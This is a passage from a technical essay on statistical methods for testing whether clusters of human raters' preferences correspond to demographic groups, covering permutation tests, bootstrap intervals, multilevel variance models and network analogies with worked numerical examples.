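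Strata seem necessary in the sexism study by Mohammadi and colleagues. Its 348 English raters worked in 58 separate groups of six, and each group labelled its own set of about 57 tweets. How often a rater says yes depends partly on those tweets, and how often a rater agrees with the majority depends on the other five people. Shuffles should therefore stay within each group, but the published chi-squared tests do not account for the groups. Under this restriction, groups whose six raters all fell in the same cluster, which labelled 14% of the tweets, contribute no evidence because swapping labels among those raters changes nothing in the table.

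Some restrictions on shuffling make the test unreliable. The analyst has to form strata without using the group labels. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) requires the same of its blocks. The set of permitted shuffles should also be closed, meaning that any two applied in a row equal another permitted shuffle. Shuffling within fixed strata meets this condition. A rule such as "swap labels only between raters who joined within a week of each other" does not, because two six-day moves can carry a label twelve days. Barber and Ramdas construct an example with this kind of distance limit in which the labels have no effect, yet with $n$ observations the p-value is $1/n$ or less about 18% of the time. For 200 raters, that would be a false positive at p ≤ 0.005 in nearly one study out of five. They also prove that applying two random shuffles in succession, each with half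 the distance limit, keeps the false positive rate to at most double the nominal rate, but sorting raters into weekly strata is simpler.

### Why the rater is the unit

Counting ratings instead of people makes a table look far more reliable than it is. If each person in the 20-rater study had judged 20 items, counting ratings would lower the p-value from 0.18 to less than one in a trillion.

The problem is just as serious when age and cluster are unrelated. With ten raters in each age band and ten in each cluster, any split other than five and five now counts as significant at the 5% level. Such splits occur by chance in 66% of these studies.

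Shuffling labels among single ratings has the same fault. Its null hypothesis is that raters have no stable habits of their own, which is nearly always false. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested this hypothesis deliberately, using the explanations that annotators wrote for their labels. It randomly reassigned the explanations among the annotators within each item, 5,000 times. On one dataset, annotator identity accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variance in features of the explanations, against 0.6% after shuffling, and no shuffle reached the real figure. This is good evidence that individuals differ consistently, but no evidence that any known group does. Shuffling ratings one by one would tend to make individual differences look like group differences.

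*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a framework for finding rater groups that agree unusually well or badly, handles this correctly. It keeps all the annotations in place and shuffles whole demographic profiles among the raters, so each person's ratings stay together.

### An interval for the overlap

The bootstrap can give a range for the size of the overlap, which a p-value does not. The analyst draws as many raters as the study had, at random with replacement, and keeps all of each rater's ratings and labels. The analyst then refits the preference model on this new sample, reassigns the clusters, recomputes the measure, and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the range. If the data determined the number of clusters, the analyst should also repeat that selection for each sample. Refitting may renumber the clusters, but ARI, AMI and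 V don't depend on the numbering.

Skipping the refit treats the clusters as known. For the 70/30 table of 200 raters, resampling with fixed clusters gives an interval for V of roughly 0.27 to 0.53. Refitting usually widens the interval, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier example with ten pairs about tone and ten about politics, both preferences were equally strong, so a two-cluster model could split the raters either way. If the original fit split them by tone, V between clusters and party is zero, and an interval with fixed clusters stays near zero. With refitting, many resamples would split by party instead and give a V above 0.9. Two clusters are too few to describe these raters, and only the interval with refitting shows this.

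The permutation test is the right way to test whether the overlap exceeds chance. The bootstrap is a poor test of this because V is never negative and resampling adds random unevenness, so the lower end of the interval will usually be above zero even for clusters unrelated to the rater groups.

### Using type probabilities

The simplest alternative to hard assignment is to compare the average type probability in each group and get the p-value by shuffling labels as before. This works with fractional counts because the chance level comes from the shuffles.

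Averaging the probabilities understates the difference between groups, though. If 80% of younger raters and 40% of older raters are truly type 1, the averages for the four blunt-or-diplomatic prompts in the first section come out at about 72% and 48%. Both are too close to 60% because the model used that overall share to calculate every rater's probability, and four choices per person provide too little evidence to outweigh it fully.

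Estimating each group's shares directly avoids the problem. Let $L_{ik}$ be the probability of rater $i$'s choices under type $k$, which the fitted reward functions supply, $\pi_k$ the overall share of type $k$, and $\pi_{k|g}$ its share within group $g$. The analyst keeps the reward functions fixed, finds the group shares that make the observed choices most probable, and computes

$$T=\sum_i\log\frac{\sum_k \pi_{k|g(i)}\,L_{ik}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,L_{ik}}.$$

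$T$ is large when separate shares for each group explain the choices much better than common shares do. Raters whose choices fit both types equally well add almost nothing to $T$. As before, shuffling the labels gives the p-value.

### When both groupings are estimates

A value group derived from survey answers is an estimate, just as a cluster is. *Are Clusterings of Multiple Data Views Independent?* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2019) studies this situation. A view is one set of measurements on a group of people, so the ratings would be one view and the survey answers another. If we cluster each view and cross-tabulate the assignments, we could apply a chi-squared test to the table, or the closely related G-test, whose statistic is $2N$ times the mutual information. But both tests assume that the pairs of labels are independent draws from the true joint distribution of memberships. Estimated assignments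 violate this assumption because they contain errors and because each person's assignment depends on everybody else's data through the fitted model.

The model gives each person two latent types, one for their ratings and one for their survey answers. Each entry $\Pi_{kk'}$ of the matrix $\Pi$ is the share of people with rating type $k$ and survey type $k'$. The model assumes that ratings and survey answers are independent given the two types. The null hypothesis is that $\Pi_{kk'}=\pi_k\rho_{k'}$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of people with rating type $k$ and $\rho_{k'}$ is the share with survey type $k'$, so knowing one type does not help predict the other.

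The test begins by fitting an ordinary mixture model to each view separately. With those results fixed, it finds the $\Pi$ that makes the combined data most probable while keeping the shares in each view as estimated. If $M_{ik'}$ is the probability of person $i$'s survey answers under survey type $k'$, the statistic is

$$T=\sum_i\log\frac{\sum_{k,k'}\Pi_{kk'}\,L_{ik}\,M_{ik'}}{\big(\sum_k\pi_k L_{ik}\big)\big(\sum_{k'}\rho_{k'}M_{ik'}\big)}.$$

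This reduces to the formula for recorded labels when the survey types are certain, and to half the G-test statistic when both sets of types are certain.

Gao and colleagues call this a pseudo-likelihood-ratio test because a true likelihood-ratio test would refit all the parameters together. Doing so would require a specialized algorithm, which can stop at different local optima with and without the null hypothesis and can produce a negative statistic. The usual chi-squared approximation performs badly for their test, so they shuffle the people in the second view and re-estimate only $\Pi$ each time.

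They simulated 2,000 datasets per setting, with six clusters in each view. The test rejected true null hypotheses close to the intended 5% of the time, even when fitted with the wrong number of clusters. Fitting too many clusters made real associations harder to detect. Fitting too few sometimes made them easier to detect, because merged clusters can be easier to recover from noisy data. The new test detected more real associations than a G-test on hard assignments when samples were small or clusters overlapped, and about as many otherwise.

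The G-test with its standard chi-squared p-values did not control false positives. Low cell counts may explain much of this, since six clusters in each view make a table of 36 cells. Shuffling one set of cluster assignments corrects the p-values, because if the views are unrelated and the analyst clustered them separately, every pairing of the two sets is equally likely, even when the assignments are inaccurate. The full method's main advantage over the shuffled test is therefore its greater sensitivity to real associations.

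Gao and colleagues applied the test to the Pioneer 100 study, which took clinical, protein and metabolite measurements from 108 healthy people at three points in time. For each type of data, clusters from the first time point were related to clusters from the third, with p below 0.0001 in all three comparisons. Across different types of data at the same time point, only three of nine comparisons had p-values below 0.05 (0.004, 0.020 and 0.034), and only the smallest is below 0.0056, the 5% threshold divided by nine. The weaker results across data types could mean that people group differently in each type, but the comparisons used only 60 to 98 participants, and noise could have hidden a weak association.

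For raters, the test is useful when the same people supply both the ratings and the survey answers, and the analyst clusters both. *Co-Clustering Multi-View Data Using the Latent Block Model* (Tobin, Black and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test to models that group the columns of each view as well as the people, which here would be items and raters. Shuffling the observed labels is enough for age, country or party. It is also enough when a fixed scoring rule, developed earlier on other people, assigns each rater to a value group, because the group then depends only on that rater's answers.

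In either case, rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the two sets of answers are related, which can also result from similar questions or from a response style that affects both.

### Many attributes and many numbers of clusters

A rater survey may record 20 attributes. If none is related to the clusters, and the attributes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by 20 (the Bonferroni correction) gives 0.0025 and lowers this chance to just under 5%. The analyst then needs at least 399 shuffles, because fewer can't produce a p-value that small.

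Bonferroni is needlessly strict when attributes are correlated, as age, education and marital status are. The maximum-statistic correction accounts for the correlation. The analyst shuffles whole profiles, keeping each rater's 20 labels together, computes the overlap for every attribute, and keeps only the largest value. An attribute's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles, with 1 added as before, whose largest value is at least that attribute's observed overlap. If all 20 attributes were copies of one another, the correction would leave their p-values unchanged. The overlaps need to be on a common scale before the analyst takes the maximum, because an attribute with ten categories gets a higher V by chance than one with two. Subtracting each attribute's average over the shuffles and dividing by its standard deviation is usually enough.

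Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. In a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations judged for safety by 104 people, they tested ten age, gender and race groups on three measures of agreement. Four of the 30 results had p below 0.05, and none survived the correction. Those four are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because the test counts only the tail on whichever side of the median the observed value falls, so about 10% of null results, or three in 30, would have p below 0.05. The evidence was much stronger in a larger dataset of offensiveness ratings by 4,309 people, where 13 of 42 comparisons for age, gender and region survived the correction.

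An analyst who tries every number of clusters from two to eight and reports only the one with the best overlap has also made seven attempts to find a match. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would give a 30% chance of at least one false match. Solutions with similar numbers of clusters resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

The number of clusters should be chosen from the ratings alone. Mohammadi and colleagues chose three clusters for their English raters by silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For the Spanish raters, the score was highest with two clusters, but they rejected that solution because one cluster contained raters whose share of yes answers ranged from 7% to 89% of tweets. This judgement used no demographic data, so it doesn't bias the comparison with gender or age. An analyst who has already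 looked at the overlap for every number of clusters can still run a valid test by computing all seven overlaps in every shuffle, on a common scale, and keeping the largest.

### Significance and size

For two equal groups and two equal clusters, V is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 raters, this threshold is 0.20. With the 1,500 raters in PRISM, it is 0.05, which corresponds to a cluster that contains 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other. That split is too even to justify treating the cluster as representative of either group.

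A large pathology study shows the same thing. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) grouped the diagnoses of 5,844 bladder specimens into eight clusters and found a significant association with race, with a V of 0.077. Unrelated clusters would give a V of about 0.035 by the chance formula for chi-squared, so the association may be real, but it is tiny.

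Gao and colleagues use the effective rank of $\Pi$, the sum of its singular values divided by the largest, to measure the size of the association. It is 1 for independent clusterings and can't exceed the smaller of the two cluster counts. For the 70/30 table it is 1.4. In the Pioneer 100 data, they describe the association over time as strong for clinical measurements, with an effective rank of 1.63 out of a possible 2, and weak for metabolites, with 1.2 out of a possible 3. Both had p below 0.0001.

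Non-significant results need the same care. In the sexism study, V was at most 0.13 for any attribute and below 0.07 for gender and age, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographics have negligible predictive power over labelling behaviour. Their data make a strong match with gender very unlikely, but with 348 raters and three clusters, the test would have detected a true V of 0.10 for gender only about 37% of the time.

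## Testing whether group labels explain the ratings directly

Low overlap between clusters and groups can mean that the groups don't differ in their preferences, or that they differ in ways the clusters don't capture. A contingency table can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't contain the ratings, so the analyst has to compare the groups' ratings directly.

In the earlier example of 100 raters who judged ten pairs about tone and ten about politics, a two-cluster model split the raters by tone, and V between clusters and party was zero. But on each political pair, voters of one party chose a given response 80% of the time, compared with 20% for voters of the other. An analyst who looked only at V would wrongly conclude that party made no difference.

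### Agreement within and between groups

GRASP, the framework from Prabhakaran and colleagues, compares how well the members of a group agree with each other and how well they agree with everybody else. Its main measure of in-group cohesion is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pairs of raters on the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Cross-group cohesion uses the same idea, but each pair has one rater from inside the group and one from outside. The Group Association Index (GAI) is the first figure divided by the second:

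$$\text{GAI}=\frac{\text{in-group cohesion}}{\text{cross-group cohesion}}.$$

If two members of a group disagree on 35% of items, a member and an outsider disagree on 40%, and chance disagreement is 50%, the cohesion figures are 0.30 within the group and 0.20 with outsiders. The GAI is then 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. A value near 1 means that group membership makes little difference to agreement. A value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, usually because the group contains people with opposing views. Shuffling whole profiles among raters, as before, gives a p-value for the index.

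On the chatbot safety data, Latine raters were the only group defined by a single attribute with a significant GAI (1.14) before correction for multiple tests. White raters as a whole had a GAI of 0.91, but splitting them by gender gave 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women. Among groups defined by both race and gender, Asian women had the lowest significant value, 0.54. Only the result for White men, a group of nine raters, remained significant after the correction.

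The choice of cohesion measure also affected the results. White raters had a low alpha (0.145), but on an average conversation 74% of them gave the group's most common answer, the highest share of any racial group. Raters who call nearly everything safe will often agree, and alpha discounts such agreement because it is little evidence of how they distinguish one conversation from another. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the cohesion of White men to their choosing "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". This preference could reflect a shared view of safety or a shared response style.

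Region mattered more in the offensiveness data, where 4,309 people from 21 countries rated social media comments.

| Group | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |
| Sinosphere, 30 to 50 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
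| Sinosphere, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |
| Women | 0.110 | 0.108 | 1.02 |

Every GAI in the table except those for women and for the Sinosphere as a whole remained significant after the correction. The Sinosphere rows show that a broad label can hide differences between its members. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the safety of generated images, with a GAI of 1.03 for Gen Z raters overall and 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters.

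The table also shows why a study should publish both cohesion figures and not only their ratio. North America's GAI of 1.31 reflects a small difference in agreement, which was 14% of the way from chance to perfect within the region and 11% of the way with outsiders. Two North Americans therefore disagreed almost as much as a North American and an outsider did. The ratio also becomes unstable when cross-group cohesion is small, and meaningless when it is negative. In the tone-and-politics example, in-group cohesion for each party is about 0.18 and cross-group cohesion is about −0.18, which gives a GAI of −1 for groups that differ sharply. The difference between the two figures, 0.36, would be a better summary.

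### Splitting the variance of the ratings

GRASP can show that a group stands apart, but not how much of the variation in ratings its label explains. A multilevel model, which is a regression with separate terms for individual raters and items, can estimate this. For rater $i$ in group $g(i)$ and item $j$, a useful version is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+\beta_{g(i)}+u_i+v_j+w_{g(i)j}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\beta$ is the group's average shift, $u_i$ is the rater's own departure from the group average, and $v_j$ is the item's effect. The term $w$ allows a group to rate a particular item higher or lower than its usual shift would predict, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. If items are spread evenly across raters, the variances of these parts add up to the total. Suppose a study with two equal age bands and a five-point scale finds the following:

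| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.30 | 20% |
| Group | 0.02 | 1% |
| Rater within group | 0.38 | 25% |
| Group by item | 0.05 | 3% |
| Residual | 0.75 | 50% |

The group share is most informative as a fraction of the variance in raters' averages, which is 0.02 + 0.38 = 0.40. The age label explains 5% of that variance. The age bands are 0.28 points apart on average, while individuals within a band have a standard deviation of 0.62. The group-by-item part is larger than the group part, so the age gap varies considerably between items. A model without $w$ would put this variation in the residual and understate how much age matters.

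*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) fitted models of this kind to 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. A model with terms only for raters and conversations explained 58.8% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The added variables explained 28.1% by themselves, so the first model had attributed most of that share to individual raters and conversations.

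That 28.1% can't be attributed to demographics alone, because collection phase was associated with the largest differences in ratings, and the third phase used different conversations and mostly different raters. The reported improvement in predictive fit, from −56,412 to −47,374, is also hard to interpret. The score is a sum over ratings, so it would shrink in magnitude if the second model used fewer of them. That may be what happened, since the magnitude fell by 16% and 44 of the 252 raters (17%) had not reported their race.

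Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between racial groups when they held the other attributes constant. But in one conversation, where the user mentioned a "lynching tree", 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters reported a safety problem. This is the kind of difference that $w$ can capture and an average across conversations can hide. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

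Leaving out the rater term has the same effect as counting ratings instead of people. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, analysed 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, controlling for the item but not the rater, and found significant differences by race and age. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the regression with a term for each rater, and none of the demographic effects remained significant. For example, raters aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points below the reference age group in both versions, but the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.159 and the p-value from about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.06.

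The estimate stayed the same because the rater term changes only how much independent evidence the ratings count as. Suppose each person gives $m$ ratings, and differences between raters account for a share $\rho$ of the variance left after controlling for items. The correct squared standard error is then about $1+(m-1)\rho$ times the naive one. Here $m$ is about 50 and the squared standard error grew by a factor of 12.8, which implies that $\rho$ is about 0.24. Treating each rating as independent therefore made the study look almost 13 times larger than it was.

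Maurer and colleagues also fitted a larger model with 113 linguistic features of the comments. No demographic attribute had a clear effect by itself, but hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Such findings may depend on which people took part. When the researchers split the 4,309 raters of the offensiveness data above into two random halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both.

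*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that raters' recorded characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in ten datasets of subjective judgements about text. They explained over 70% in the American National Election Studies, so a low share in one task is not evidence that the same attributes are uninformative in others.

Recording many attributes can inflate these shares. *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional responses to news, entered 47 into its model at once. In a study of 300 raters, 47 unrelated variables would explain about 47/299, or 16%, of the differences between raters' averages by chance. The analyst can measure this inflation by shuffling whole attribute profiles among raters and refitting the model.

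The residual contains both noise and each rater's stable reactions to particular items. Differences between latent types mostly fall in the residual, because types usually disagree about which items are good rather than about how high to score in general. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports a residual share of 49% for ratings of photographs, 60% for jokes and 68% for odours. Some odours were rated more than once, and the residuals from these repeated ratings correlated at 0.31. If that holds for the other odours, roughly a third of the residual, or a fifth of the total variance, was stable personal taste. Clusters could reflect this taste even if every recorded attribute had a group share of zero.

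### The same problem in networks

Network researchers worked through this problem earlier. They use community detection algorithms to divide a network's members, called nodes, into communities based on their links. They then often judge the algorithm by how well its communities match a recorded attribute of the nodes, known as metadata. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that this is a mistake. They prove that different processes, each with its own true communities, can produce exactly the same network, so the links alone can't establish which communities are the true ones. A recorded attribute doesn't establish this either, because it may have had no part in forming the links.

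Applying their work to raters is an analogy, although Peel and colleagues themselves describe community detection as the network version of clustering. Raters correspond to nodes, ratings to links, clusters to communities and group labels to metadata. They give four explanations for a poor match, and each has a counterpart in a table of ratings:

| In a network | By analogy, in a rater-by-item table |
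|---|---|
| The attribute is irrelevant to the links | Age has no bearing on the ratings |
| The attribute and the communities reflect different aspects of the network | Party affects the political items, while the clusters reflect tone |
| There are no communities, or too few links to detect them | Raters share one set of preferences, or each gave too few ratings |
| The algorithm performed poorly | The fitting procedure stopped at a poor solution |

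Their first method, the blockmodel entropy significance test, checks whether an attribute is relevant without using detected communities. It groups the nodes by attribute and fits a stochastic blockmodel, in which the probability of a link depends only on the groups of the two nodes. It then calculates the entropy, here the number of bits needed to record the network once the model is known, and uses a permutation test to compare it with the entropy under shuffled labels.

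The analogous test for a table of choices between two responses would give each group its own choice probability on every item. In the tone-and-politics example, a political choice takes 1 bit to record without the party label and 0.72 bits with it. The label doesn't reduce the bits needed for the tone pairs, so the average over all 20 pairs is 0.86 bits. Shuffled labels would leave the average close to 1. The party labels would therefore pass this test easily, even though they have no overlap with the clusters.

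*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used a similar control in a model that predicts toxicity ratings. The study added components for raters' sociodemographic groups and compared the results with those from randomly assigned groups. The real groups did not significantly improve performance.

A second method from Peel and colleagues, the neoSBM, examines how the labels relate to the best partition. It starts with every node in its labeled group, then lets some nodes move to whichever community fits best, with a fixed penalty for each node allowed to move. As the analyst lowers the penalty, more nodes move and the partition changes from the labels to the best partition available. If the fit improves steadily, the labels are a rough version of the communities. If it stays flat and then jumps, the labels and the communities are separate optima, each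 fitting better than any partition close to it.

The analyst would start with the raters in a table of ratings grouped by party, then allow a few more at a time to change cluster. Suppose the tone preferences are slightly stronger than the political ones, so that the tone split fits best overall. Moving only a few raters away from the party split makes the fit worse, so the best available fit stays flat until enough raters can move for the clusters to represent tone, and then it jumps. This pattern would show that party and tone are two real divisions, and that party isn't a noisy measurement of tone.

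Peel and colleagues applied both methods to the friendships, working relationships and requests for advice reported by lawyers at a corporate law firm. In the friendship network, office location had a p-value below one in a million, while law school had a p-value of 0.134. Yet they concluded from the neoSBM that law school was more closely associated with the network's large-scale organisation. The path from the law school labels to the best partition was smooth, whereas the path from the office labels crossed a separate optimum.

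That conclusion looks doubtful, because labels unrelated to the network would not be at an optimum of their own and so could also produce a smooth path. The neoSBM is therefore safer to use after an attribute has passed the significance test, and the law school attribute had not passed it.

### Measuring how relevant a label is

The significance test has limits of its own. Once the real labels beat every shuffle, the p-value can't fall any further, so it can't rank two relevant attributes. Entropy also falls as the number of groups grows, which makes it a poor basis for comparing gender with country. Mangold and Roth (2024), in *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length*, address both problems with a measure called metablox. They replace entropy with description length, $\Sigma$, which adds the information needed to describe the model itself and therefore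 penalises extra groups. Their measure is

$$\gamma=\frac{\Sigma_{\text{labels}}-\Sigma_{\text{best}}}{\Sigma_{\text{shuffled}}-\Sigma_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{best}}$ belongs to the best partition found, and $\Sigma_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the value that only 1% of shuffles beat. If the best partition has a description length of 1,000, the shuffled threshold is 1,200 and the labels give 1,050, then γ is 50/200 = 0.25. A value of 0 means that the labels describe the network as well as the best partition does, and a value of 1 or more means that they are not relevant.

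In the law firm's friendship network, Mangold and Roth found that office was relevant and law school was not. This agrees with the earlier p-values but, as they note, contradicts the neoSBM interpretation. They also found that the type of law a person practised was strongly related to who asked whom for advice, but not to friendship. Similarly, age might explain people's ratings of humour but not their ratings of medical advice, so a result for one set of items shouldn't be generalised to raters' preferences as a whole.

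Labels can score well on γ without resembling the best partition. In the 100-rater example, party and tone describe the choices about equally well, so the rating version of γ would be close to 0 for party, a good score, even though V between party and the tone clusters is 0. However, γ tends to be lower in networks with stronger communities, even if the labels match those communities no better, so it is safer to compare attributes within one dataset than to compare datasets.

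### Reading the two results together

The direct test and the overlap measure give four combinations.

| | Clusters overlap with labels | Clusters do not overlap with labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels explain ratings** | The groups differ, and the clusters may reflect that difference | The groups differ on something the clusters missed |
| **Labels do not explain ratings** | The results conflict, so one of the analyses needs checking | The study found no group difference on these items |

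When both results are positive, the next step is to check whether the items on which the groups differ are also the items on which the clusters differ. For example, age could overlap with the clusters because older raters prefer diplomatic answers, while most of the age gap in ratings comes from political items on which the clusters don't differ.

If the labels explain the ratings but the clusters don't match them, the model may have too few clusters. With four clusters instead of two, the tone-and-politics data would form one cluster for each combination of tone preference and party. Each cluster would contain voters of only one party, so homogeneity would rise from 0 to nearly 1. The group difference may also be too small to produce clusters, like the 0.28-point age gap in the variance example. In that case, adding clusters is unlikely to help.

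Group labels should rarely match the clusters without explaining any of the ratings, because the clusters come from the ratings. When this does happen, a likely cause is that the direct test compares only group averages. Suppose the raters judge only the political pairs and each party's preferred response is listed first half the time. The clusters would match the parties almost perfectly, but both parties would choose the first response 50% of the time, and a model without the group-by-item term would find no difference between them. Alternatively, the clusters may reflect which items people saw, which the multilevel model has already accounted for through its item term.

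When both results are negative, the conclusion depends on how large a difference the study could have missed. In the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, the 95% interval for the gap between raters aged 25 to 29 and the reference group runs from about −0.61 to +0.02. The gap isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a difference of more than half a point on a five-point scale.

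## Rater noise and the number of ratings per rater

Clusters can match known groups poorly because each rater gave too few ratings. With so little data per rater, a model puts many raters in the wrong cluster, and the contingency table shows a weak match even if the latent types and known groups coincide exactly.

### How assignment error weakens a perfect match

Suppose 100 raters under 40 are all type 1 and 100 older raters are all type 2, but the model puts each rater in the wrong cluster with probability $e$ = 0.30. Cluster 1 will contain about 70 younger raters and 30 older ones, which is the 70/30 table from earlier. V is 0.40 and ARI is 0.16, although age determines type completely.

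With two equally common types and the same error rate for both,

$$V_{\text{observed}}\approx(1-2e)\,V_{\text{true}},\qquad \text{ARI}_{\text{observed}}\approx(1-2e)^2\,\text{ARI}_{\text{true}}.$$

The factor contains $2e$ because every misassigned rater both leaves the matching cell and joins a mismatched one.

The size of $e$ depends on how many choices each rater makes and how much the types differ. Suppose type 1 raters choose the blunt response 60% of the time and type 2 raters 40% of the time, and the analyst assigns each rater by majority. After five choices, the analyst puts a type 1 rater in the wrong cluster if the rater chose the blunt response at most twice. The probability of this is 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317. The table gives the highest overlap to expect under a perfect match. Its last column, entropy R², is the share of the uncertainty about a rater's type that the choices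 remove.

| How often each type chooses blunt | Choices per rater | Assignment error | Highest V | Highest ARI | Entropy R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 5 | 32% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 60% and 40% | 15 | 21% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 60% and 40% | 25 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 80% and 20% | 5 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Only divisive items, on which the types tend to answer differently, help assign raters to types. If one item in three is divisive, 15 choices provide as much evidence as 5 choices on divisive items alone. How sharply the items divide the types also matters, and 5 choices on sharply divisive items provide more evidence than 25 on items that barely divide the types. With 15 choices per rater on weakly divisive items, even a modest ARI of 0.30 is close to the best possible result.

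V is lower when the types are unequal in size. If 80% of raters are type 1 and the error rate is 20% for both types, a perfect match gives a V of 0.51, compared with 0.60 for types of equal size. Half the members of the smaller cluster are misassigned type 1 raters. When the groups are also estimates, V is multiplied by $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$, so it can reach only about 0.49 for the earlier pair of groupings with 85% accuracy.

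### Estimating the cap

The error rate is unknown in real studies, but the ratings can be used to estimate it. One way is to split each rater's ratings into two random halves, fit and cluster each half separately, and compare the resulting clusters. Both sets of clusters contain errors, so V between them is about $(1-2e_h)^2$, where $e_h$ is the error rate when clustering on half the ratings. The square root, $1-2e_h$, is the cap on V for clusters built from half of each rater's ratings.

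Suppose each rater made 50 choices of the 60/40 kind, split into two halves of 25. Each half has an error rate of 15%, so V between the halves is about 0.48 and the cap is √0.48 = 0.69. Using all 50 choices lowers the error rate to about 8% and raises the cap to about 0.84. Using 0.48 as the cap would make any observed match look much closer to perfect than it is.

The two halves need a similar mix of items. If most of the tone pairs fell in one half and most of the political pairs in the other, the clusters from each half would differ even without noise. With data like PRISM, each conversation should stay within one half, because splitting it can make the halves look too consistent when they share a rater's mood or topic from the same occasion.

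Showing raters the same item twice measures the noise in each person's answers. A rater who chooses a response with probability $p$ gives the same answer both times with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 68% for an 80/20 preference and 52% for a 60/40 one. If raters agree with themselves on only 52% of repeats, two rater types can hardly differ by more than 60/40 against 40/60, because a type's average preference can't be stronger than its members' preferences.

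Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Each rater would then need to rate roughly 190 to 400 items, far more than most preference studies collect. Even with 20 repeats, one rater's agreement rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so repeats are better for estimating the average noise in a study than for judging individual raters.

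The analyst can use simulation to estimate the cap on ARI for the actual design. They draw a type for every rater from the fitted shares, generate choices on the items that rater saw, refit the model, and compare the new clusters with the types drawn. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what ARI to expect if the types matched the known groups perfectly, allowing for error in fitting the types. The method assumes that the model describes the raters correctly, but real members of a type differ from one another, so the true cap is probably somewhat lower.

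The fitted type probabilities give a quicker estimate of the error rate, because a rater whose largest probability is 0.89 has an 11% chance of being in the wrong cluster. Averaged over the raters in the earlier example with four blunt-or-diplomatic prompts, the error rate is 14%, and raters who split two and two account for 9 of those 14 percentage points. But a model that has memorised its training data will be far too confident. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe, a personalised reward model, predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones. Type probabilities from a model like this should come from choices it was not trained on.

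Dividing the observed V by the cap estimates the true V. If the 70/30 table came from raters who each made 15 choices of the 60/40 kind, the corrected V would be 0.40/0.57 = 0.70. The interval's endpoints should also be divided by the cap, so 0.27 to 0.53 becomes 0.47 to 0.92. This range does not account for uncertainty in the cap.

### More raters or more ratings

Recruiting more raters makes the contingency table more precise, but it doesn't reduce assignment error once the types are well estimated. With 15 choices of the 60/40 kind and a perfect match between types and groups, V is 0.57 ± 0.11 for 200 raters and 0.57 ± 0.01 for 20,000, although it would be 1 without assignment error. The direct comparisons of group ratings in the previous section don't have this limit, because they don't assign raters to types.

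With a fixed budget, spending more on one of the two needs leaves less for the other. All the designs below use 3,000 choices of the 60/40 kind, and the last column is calculated as if the error rate were known.

| Design | Observed V, perfect match | Observed V, true V of 0.20 | Standard error of corrected V, true V of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 raters, 5 choices each | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 200 raters, 15 choices each | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
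| 120 raters, 25 choices each | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The observed values vary a lot between designs, but the precision of the corrected value hardly changes. Using many raters with a few choices each therefore seems reasonable for a study that only needs to detect some association. But the analyst also has to estimate the error rate and the types, and five weak choices per person are a poor basis for both. With so little evidence, a group label may even predict a new rating better than the cluster does. Collecting more choices per rater is safer when the clusters themselves matter, for example because the analyst wants to describe or name them.

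### Correcting the table

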